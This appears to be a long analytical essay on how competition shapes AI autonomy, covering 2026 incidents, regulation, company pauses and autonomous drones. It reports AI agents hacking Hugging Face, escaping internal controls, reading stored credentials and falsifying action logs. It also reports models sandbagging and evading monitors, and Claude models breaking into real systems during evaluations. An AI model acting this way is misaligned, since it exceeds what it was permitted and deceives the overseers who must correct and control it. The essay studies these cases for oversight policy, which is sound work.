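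A day's notice would have been barely enough in this case. Much of the intrusion took place within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If agents gain a new kind of access every few hours, a weekly safety meeting or a manager who reads alerts in the morning is too slow. OpenAI says it is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would reduce *D* to minutes for any problem the monitor recognizes but wouldn't change it for the rest.

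OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so its estimate partly reflects hindsight. The monitors also rely heavily on what a model writes in its chain of thought. The agents in July disclosed a lot there, and some wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors detecting it.

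In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol. The drop is harder to interpret because Astra is also better at avoiding flags. But the improvement is probably real, because Astra did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests too, and OpenAI found the evasion mostly when it had asked the model to evade.

### Warning or jump?

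OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot," and there is a good case for that reading. The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials, which is bad for Hugging Face but far from a catastrophe. OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Within days the company had shut down the research model and locked away its weights, and it later paused some training of its newest models. OpenAI also found that running the test with ChatGPT's production instructions and controls cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so much of the danger came from not applying existing safeguards to this kind of internal work.

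Other companies may have learned the same lesson. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

But this account makes the eight weeks look better than they were. If small steps are useful because people respond to the first ones, these steps did not serve their purpose. The small warnings came in May and June, when the agents had reached only the internet and one internal server, and neither warning led to an adequate response. That came only after a break-in at another company, followed by administrator access at OpenAI. Inside OpenAI, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

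Hugging Face also noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced it on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

The jump reading therefore fits the period up to July 20 better. The warning reading depends on what happens next time, particularly on whether *D* is now really measured in minutes. Nobody can know that until another group of agents tries something the monitors weren't built to catch.

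These agents were also easy to catch. They left tens of thousands of messages on a server that belonged to OpenAI and used it so heavily that it crashed. They were trying to raise a test score, which the break-in did not improve. Some refused to join in, and others argued about whether an action was ethical. A patient system with a larger aim would presumably have been harder to notice. Nobody stopped 700 conspicuous agents from regaining internet access and then running programs on another company's servers, so an AI company's failure to notice stealthier agents is weak evidence that it has none.

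Competition's role is harder to judge. OpenAI reduced the safeguards to get an accurate measurement, which it would have wanted even without rivals. There is no public evidence that on-call staff let the June test continue to protect a release date. Competition probably matters more indirectly, because a company that trains models faster runs more tests like this one. Each test puts the company's most capable model to work with its weakest safeguards, so a test meant to measure the size of an increase in autonomy can itself cause that increase.

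### Seven months at Anthropic

Anthropic was also slow to notice what its models were doing. The company's 2026 paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Because the models didn't have to escape from anything, these cases are weaker evidence of persistence than the ones at OpenAI, but they are equally strong evidence that a company can take a long time to notice such activity.

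One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and reported three incidents in July, but the search missed a set of records that included the January case. Staff found those records in August while preparing material for METR.

*D* was therefore about seven months, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public one month into that period. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 followed in April. When METR agreed in March that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, nobody at either organization knew that an early version had broken into a real system. The incident might not have changed METR's conclusion, but people should know about small failures like this when they decide whether to take the next step.

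Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other case of similar severity. Keeping records on this scale lets a company find its mistakes eventually, but it can't undo the decisions the company made in the meantime.

### What the law requires

Laws could shorten *D* by requiring companies to tell someone outside about internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and found that most used the word "deploy" in a way that could cover more than public release. Some explicitly included internal use. The rules that now matter most treat internal use in three different ways.

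California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months, but the public doesn't see these. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. If Calvin is right that Anthropic's compliance framework commits the company to nothing on internal deployment, the state has very little to enforce there.

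SB 53 also requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one requires only that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Wijk and colleagues found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records they evaluated contained successful, though small, falsifications. However, the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer and may not have taken OpenAI's security staff into account.

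New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's law.

Both deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI had treated the late May sighting as a discovery, California's deadline would have fallen around June 10 and New York's around May 29, both at least a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But word of the sighting didn't reach the people who handle incidents, and nothing had happened yet that clearly counted as an incident. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days shortens the last part of *D*, after the company understands what it has seen, but nearly all the delay at OpenAI and Anthropic came before that.

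The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and to secure their models. The Next Web points out that these duties apply only once a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model that led the attack. The law's introductory text also exempts models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether speeding up research on the next product counts as purely internal. GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller part in the attack, which might bring some of the incident within the rules.

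The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, goes somewhat further. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. But the code can't extend the act to models that the act doesn't cover. A company could follow both and still keep its most capable model in-house for a year with no duty to tell the EU what it was doing.

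The law on this is not settled. Anthropic gave Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing. Fifteen states didn't wait for new rules before telling OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

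### What outside reviewers could see

Most of what outsiders know about internal deployment comes from companies that agreed to give them access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from agents they used internally for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, and invited them back twice when they asked for more.

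But OpenAI also decided what Wijk and colleagues would investigate. Their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the late May sighting and the July 19 alert. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope. They could therefore describe in detail how the agents behaved, but they did not examine why nobody stopped them, which is the most important question for *D*. They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time. They said this had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

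Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a similar outside check of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no redactions.

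Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They credited this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

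If the main protection is that the models are too weak to do serious harm, it will shrink as they improve. A company that relied on strong monitoring could show that the monitoring would also work on the next model, but one that relies on the models' weakness has to make its case again for each new model, and evidence from the last one doesn't help much. A low-risk finding for July 2026 would then not be a very good reason to give the models of 2027 the same access.

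Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is the safeguard most likely to catch a misbehaving internal agent, and a careful reader of the public report would have been too confident in it. The public report did include unflattering material, such as a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Still, the review is direct evidence that what companies withhold can change an expert's assessment.

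Competition gives companies a respectable reason to withhold information about their internal models. According to METR, Anthropic said its heavy redactions to the assessment of its research speed were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That may well be true, and publishing the details could have sped up the race. But it also means that the closer the rivals are, the less outsiders can learn about how large the latest internal advance was.

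One solution is to let a few trusted reviewers see everything and publish only their verdict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody has an accepted method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas a financial auditor can check a company's accounts against rules that everyone accepts. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra thinks other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it before anyone can write standards worth auditing against.

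A model that stays inside the company also produces less evidence about how it behaves. Weeks of public use helped reassure METR (2026) about Opus 4.6. In that time, thousands of customers could try the model on their own work, and many would have complained loudly if it had misbehaved. Only Anthropic's staff could watch Model 2, and they relied on the company's own monitoring.

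## Whether companies slow down while rivals continue

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. They were close competitors, and both were preparing to go public. Both stopped some of their training, although in the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-company example, neither would have slowed down, whatever it expected the other to do. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI soon launched its most capable model yet.

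### What OpenAI stopped

As soon as OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running its most capable models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI didn't give exact dates, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of a partial halt by July 29, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

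OpenAI then found a second reason to slow down. Astra, a new model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Most of the dates up to the launch come from Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

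| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Said it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and slowed its development |
| August 18 | Announced the two-week pause, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical, but that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| September 3 | Released GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations |
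| September 4 | Began giving it to Business and Pro customers |
| Within days of launch | Began giving it to Plus subscribers |
| November 17 | Released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to most paying customers at once |

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI's announcement did not mention a pause in pretraining. The large run that OpenAI held until August 28 was for future versions of Astra, so the longest part of the pause did little to delay the version it was about to sell.

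OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no figure for either. A spokesperson said Astra's release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks." A two-week delay would be short even in AI, because if time horizons grow tenfold a year, they grow by about 9% in two weeks.

OpenAI said that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If a company monitored all its computing this way, it would get about a sixth less done with the same chips, equivalent to losing nearly nine weeks a year. OpenAI loses less than that because it monitors only part of its work, but the loss continues after the pause. OpenAI also extended this monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. This continuing loss of capacity is probably better evidence of restraint than the two-week pause.

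### A one-day head start

OpenAI first gave Astra to organizations in Daybreak, its program for vetted users. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early access was meant to let businesses fix their weaknesses. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Business and Pro customers began to receive the model only a day later. According to Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus*, subscribers on the $20 Plus plan got it within days, though not yet in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

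OpenAI widened access to Astra much faster than it had to Operator. GPT-6.2 Astra had no early stage for selected organizations. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that developers and Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users could all use it on the first day. These products aren't strictly comparable, since Operator was a new kind of agent and GPT-6.2 Astra updated a model that OpenAI had sold for almost eleven weeks. Still, nobody can learn much about a model from one day's use by a limited group.

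OpenAI released Astra's full hacking ability much more gradually than it released the model to customers. At first, only a small group of testers had the full ability, including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access once it was confident that the safeguards were well calibrated. Everyone else got a version that refused far more requests. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

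OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, using the hardest tasks from the same evaluation. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The simulation directly tested for the failure that had just occurred, but Astra's better behavior came mainly from long-running research, not from two weeks of extra work.

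Caution may not be the only reason for the stages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI saw sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, so the restricted version was also a product. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by September 11 Astra was using so much computing capacity that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A shortage like that forces a company to stagger access even if its model is perfectly safe.

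Customers pressed OpenAI not to delay. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes users' frustration at having to wait. Altman apologized and promised wider access soon. He had little reason to defend a longer trial to people who could immediately buy a competing model.

### Anthropic's quieter pause

Anthropic was the first to hold a model back because of its hacking ability. It restricted access to Mythos Preview in April and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release. OpenAI did something similar with Astra in September, after customers and governments had seen that a leading developer could sell a restricted version of its best model. A careful release by one company may therefore make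 it easier for a rival to do the same.

In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to diverge on whether to pause. On August 14, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI announced a pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that the companies had reversed their usual roles.

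Then, around the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the pause followed two incidents from late July, one involving unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute documented 19 such actions by the two companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most came from Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

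Both companies had therefore probably stopped some training at the same time in August, but the public knew only about OpenAI's pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company stops because it can see that its rival has stopped. A secret pause may still make the company's own models safer, but it can't reassure a rival that doesn't know about it.

As of September 2, only these two leading developers had disclosed a pause, although Meta had reported similar incidents. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

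The government also imposed some of that summer's restraint. In the two months before late July, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. If a company expects the government to delay its rivals as well, it loses less by waiting. The summer is therefore a poor test of what companies would do on their own.

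### A letter that asks for brakes

More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," a public statement released on July 28. It warned that once AI automates research, progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI systems. It also acknowledged that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. An early copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate that counts like these were about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and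 2% of Google's AI staff. He also points out that SpaceX's AI division was missing.

The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't commit anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause later rather than a pause now.

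The letter doesn't prove that the companies would stop if their rivals did, which is what lets both companies keep the trial stage in the hopeful version of the two-company example. Employees of companies in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely sign the same letter, because those companies would also be better off if everyone slowed down. But each of them would have reason to continue even if its rival stopped. An enforced rule would work in either case, which is a good reason for the letter to ask for government help.

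Nate Soares thought the letter was too soft. He said "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against an AI that was improving itself, and that the letter made the danger sound like an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz agreed that it understated the risk but thought a blunter text would have lost important signatures. Geoff Penington, who works at OpenAI, signed but pointed out that competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down.

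Several people then asked for more than preparation. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on September 4, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development. Two days later, Pachocki argued in an essay that developers could not keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" and that voluntary commitments should become mandatory. But as Mink noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist asks for an AI slowdown*, he did not say what measurement would trigger a pause or how long one would last. At a staff meeting that same week, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

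In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated way to pause, while OpenAI argued for a different approach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November 30, OpenAI was proposing shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, and it also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The companies' public positions had moved closer together in less than six months, during which OpenAI also released two versions of Astra.

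### What the companies had promised

OpenAI was partly keeping a written promise. Its first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document," barred it from further developing any model that was still rated Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version still committed the company to pause development at the Critical threshold while it worked out further protections.

The 2025 revision also added an exception. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "we may adjust our requirements." According to The Decoder, the main condition is that the change must not increase the overall level of risk. This condition is weaker than it sounds, because once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, a company can argue that releasing another adds very little risk, and the next company can argue the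 same.

OpenAI didn't invoke this clause in its two posts about the Astra pause. It is less clear whether the company fully kept its promise, because it slowed Astra's development without stopping all of it. It had also treated Astra as possibly Critical since August 7 but didn't settle on that rating until September 1, four days after it restarted the large run. OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough.

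The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had identified this weakness in the 2025 version, which "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It is also unclear who at OpenAI now does this work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insists that the team remains. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework again.

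Anthropic changed its policy more, withdrawing in February 2026 its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Since October 2024, the old policy had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe."

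This argument is reasonable if a company's rivals are going ahead and are less careful. But the company has to guess whether both are true, and competition gives it a reason to assume they are. In August 2026, Anthropic's closest rival was also pausing.

OpenAI had a written promise in place when it paused and Anthropic had withdrawn one, but both had just learned that their models had attacked real systems. The incidents therefore probably did more than the documents to cause the pauses. A written threshold may still have had some effect at OpenAI, where Astra faced extra delays although it had harmed nobody.

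### Models that nobody can recall

Even if every large company agreed to pause, some competition would continue from *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can't withdraw such a model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed ones.

Suppose open-weight models trail OpenAI's by four months. If OpenAI restricts a hacking ability for three months, defenders have that time to fix their systems before attackers get anything similar. If it restricts the ability for a year, attackers can use an open-weight model for the last eight months, while honest customers still wait for OpenAI's. When the lead is short, giving defenders early access therefore makes more sense than holding a model back for long. A short lead also weakens OpenAI's framework, because an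 open-weight model with Astra's abilities would be a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The rival clause could then apply to almost any threshold a few months after OpenAI reached it.

Customers can already switch to a rival's model when one refuses to help. When Hugging Face was defending itself against OpenAI's agents, it asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused because the work looked like hacking, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Refusals like this make a cautious company's product less useful to the people its safeguards are meant to protect.

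The gap may partly depend on what the leading companies do, though. Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation," according to Willison. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. To the extent that open-weight developers rely on it, a leading company that delays releasing a model may delay them too, because they can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. A pause in internal training would take longer to affect them.

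People also disagree about which danger is worse. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that a few companies will control AI. Amodei and others who want to pace development fear that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Altman wants to keep the benefits of openness, with an emergency brake for the most advanced models. That brake would let open-weight models catch up unless it also applied to their developers.

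### Restraint under pressure, or a short interruption?

One can read the summer as good news for gradual growth. Two fierce competitors each gave up weeks of training, neither collapsed, and customers received Astra with its most dangerous ability restricted. The restrictions also outlasted the crisis. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it cut the price by 20% and tightened the safeguards on hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period.

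The less reassuring reading is that OpenAI stopped because of an accident, restarted within weeks and then sold the model that had worried it. The first stage of the release lasted a day. On this view, OpenAI paused to fix a problem, as any company would after its product broke into someone else's servers, so the pause is weak evidence of whether it would wait before anything had gone wrong.

The second reading explains the timing better. OpenAI had never paused development over safety until after the Hugging Face attack. In the two-company example, an accident like that raises *L*, what a company expects to lose from another failure. Such an accident also affects recruitment, which the example left out. Several of OpenAI's safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of its researchers would have quit without a pause. Companies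 compete for researchers as well as customers, and a company that many researchers consider reckless may lose them to rivals.

But the first reading better explains what happened afterwards, particularly the continuing cost of monitoring and the limits on hacking. The evidence suggests that competition shortened the steps without removing them. The steps that survived also had a commercial use or followed a public failure, so they are weak evidence that companies will wait when neither is the case.

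A pause prompted by a worrying test result, before an accident, would be much better evidence of restraint. Astra's extra delay in August comes closest, but OpenAI had learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only weeks before. The evidence would also be stronger if a company published the results it would need to restart and stayed paused when it missed them. OpenAI said in August only that it wanted "more evidence of alignment," so outsiders can't tell whether it met a fixed standard or lowered the standard to suit the launch.

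OpenAI could settle part of the question with its launch plans from early July. The company gave up about a month of sales if Astra was then due in the first week of August, but almost none if it was already due in September. The hardest test will come when a rival or an open-weight developer releases a model that can do what Astra's restricted version does. If OpenAI keeps its limits then, even as customers leave for the other model, competition will have proved weaker than the second reading assumes.

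## Military competition and autonomous weapons

An army that waits too long to field a weapon risks more than the customers a company loses by releasing an agent too late. It may lose soldiers and territory, and meanwhile its enemy is working to make its existing weapons useless. Military competition should therefore create stronger pressure than commercial competition to increase autonomy in small steps. But armies also have a strong reason for caution, because a weapon that goes wrong can kill their own people.

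Military AI can gain autonomy without gaining much access. A drone that recognizes trucks and steers itself into one acts without approval, but it has no credentials and no plans beyond the next few minutes. It lacks the agency and motivation that Carlsmith lists as prerequisites for power-seeking, so even a million flights without incident would not show whether an AI agent would seize power. Only general-purpose agents with broad access to military networks can provide that evidence. Drones are still worth studying because they show what armies do when removing a person from a decision wins battles.

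### Speed, jamming and secrecy

Suppose a warship detects missiles 27 kilometers away, approaching at 900 meters a second, which gives the crew 30 seconds to respond. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship can stop at most three missiles. A captain who expects a larger attack has to switch the defenses to automatic beforehand, which removes approval from every shot at once. Navies accepted this long ago for guns used as a last line of defense, such as the American Phalanx, partly because almost anything flying at a ship that fast is a missile.

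Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so the drone must act alone or fail. Suppose a piloted drone hits its target in 75% of flights when the link holds and in none when it breaks, while a drone that steers itself over the last stretch hits in 75% of flights either way.

| Flights in which jamming cuts the link | Hit rate with a pilot | Drones needed per hit with a pilot | Drones needed per hit with automatic guidance |
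|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 38% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 15% | 6.7 | 1.3 |

Christiano expected a slightly worse product to sell well until the better one arrived. In war, the enemy can determine how much worse the earlier weapon is. As jamming spreads from 20% to 80% of flights, the advantage of automatic guidance grows from modest to fivefold, without any progress in AI.

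Secrecy mainly affects whether people can observe an increase in autonomy. Autonomy is easy to hide because it is mostly software, and two drones that look identical may differ in whether they need a pilot. An army that overestimates how autonomous its enemy's weapons are has a reason to hurry in developing its own. When a secret weapon fails, only its owner learns from it.

### The incentive to field untested weapons

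In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, uses a stock market crash to explain the danger of speed. In May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down by about 9%, and prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. Exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but nobody can halt two automated forces that are reacting to each other. Scharre calls the military version a "flash war," which could escalate before any commander understood how it had started.

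In earlier work, Scharre judged the risk of an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before a person regained control, a measure very close to exposure. A flawed drone with one warhead can make one bad strike, but if every copy shares the flaw, each one the army launches before someone notices can make another.

Scharre later argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He worried more that rival armies would cut testing short to field their systems first, which would leave all of them with less reliable weapons. Each army would skip the trial stage because it expects the other to, as in the two-company example.

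Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a country may hand decisions to machines because it fears losing to an opponent that fights at machine speed. The same fear, he argued, can tempt it to strike first in a crisis, and because neither side can easily tell how autonomous the other's weapons are, both may prepare for the worst. In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed remedies such as marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keeping autonomous weapons out of agreed areas.

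Both also take seriously the opposing argument that commanders may refuse to use a weapon they can't predict. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly past the horizon and search for an enemy ship by itself. The Navy never fired it in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s, partly because officers couldn't be sure which ship it would find.

But wanting to avoid mistakes doesn't always prevent them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are highly automated, shot down a British jet on March 23 and a US Navy jet on April 2, killing three airmen. The army had a strong reason to prevent the second accident but only ten days to do it. Commanders also have much less reason for caution when the people hit by mistake are on the other side. An army may lose nothing by striking the wrong town, so it may not notice a fault the way Hanson's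 taxi company does when it loses money.

### The last kilometer in Ukraine

Drones account for about 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, a pilot steered each small attack drone by radio, watching through its camera. Both sides have since automated parts of the flight.

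| Date | Change | Who chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine begins buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones | Human operator |
| May 2025 | Seven Russian V2U drones leave their planned mission and attack | The drones |
| October–November 2025 | Ukraine recovers V2U drones with no communication equipment | The drones, with no way to call them back |
| April 2026 | Ukraine has more than 70 AI systems in combat | Human operator |
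| July 2026 | A Russian Molniya drone kills three people at a gas station | The drone, judging by its debris |
| September 2026 | Six Ukrainian guidance systems pass a large trial | Human operator |

The Ukrainian steps were small in the sense that the operator still chose the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from the Washington research institute CSIS, found no fully autonomous weapons in the war. Software could recognize and track a target from about 1 kilometer away in combat, up from 300 meters, and from 2 kilometers in ideal conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour could therefore fly alone for 36 seconds instead of 11, and for 72 seconds at best. The scene could change in that time, for example if a bus pulled up beside a targeted truck.

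The military effect was much larger. CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Attacks that had needed eight or nine drones now often needed one or two, and soldiers could learn to use the new systems in half an hour to a day. The report's author, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government (Breaking Defense, 2025), and CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, so these figures are rougher than those from a controlled trial. CSIS also counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough. Even if the true gain was only twofold, a commander short of drones and pilots would want it.

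Ukraine built about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about one in 200 of the drones it made that year. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described only limited uses of AI in either side's drones. By April 2026, more than 70 AI and computer vision systems were in combat, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine builds AI-driven defense ecosystem as over 200 companies develop drone technologies*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Smart weapons* that it aims to put computer vision and AI on every front-line drone.

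The ministry also reported that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of 2026. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) dates the ministry's report to early September, so the number of strikes doubled about every two and a half months. That is close to the two-month doubling in the first section's example, where a three-month response was too slow.

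Ukraine's Ministry of Defence recommended six drone systems for purchase after brief testing. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports that each of seven companies had up to three attempts to fly its drone 2 kilometers, find a moving armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The six recommended systems passed by hitting the target at least twice.

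A drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing such a test. The whole trial had at most 21 attempts, so even if drones struck the wrong object in one attempt out of 20 on average, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no such error. A longer test would catch more faults, but Ukrainian soldiers would die waiting for it. If the alternative is a drone that usually misses, buying a lightly tested one could easily be the right decision.

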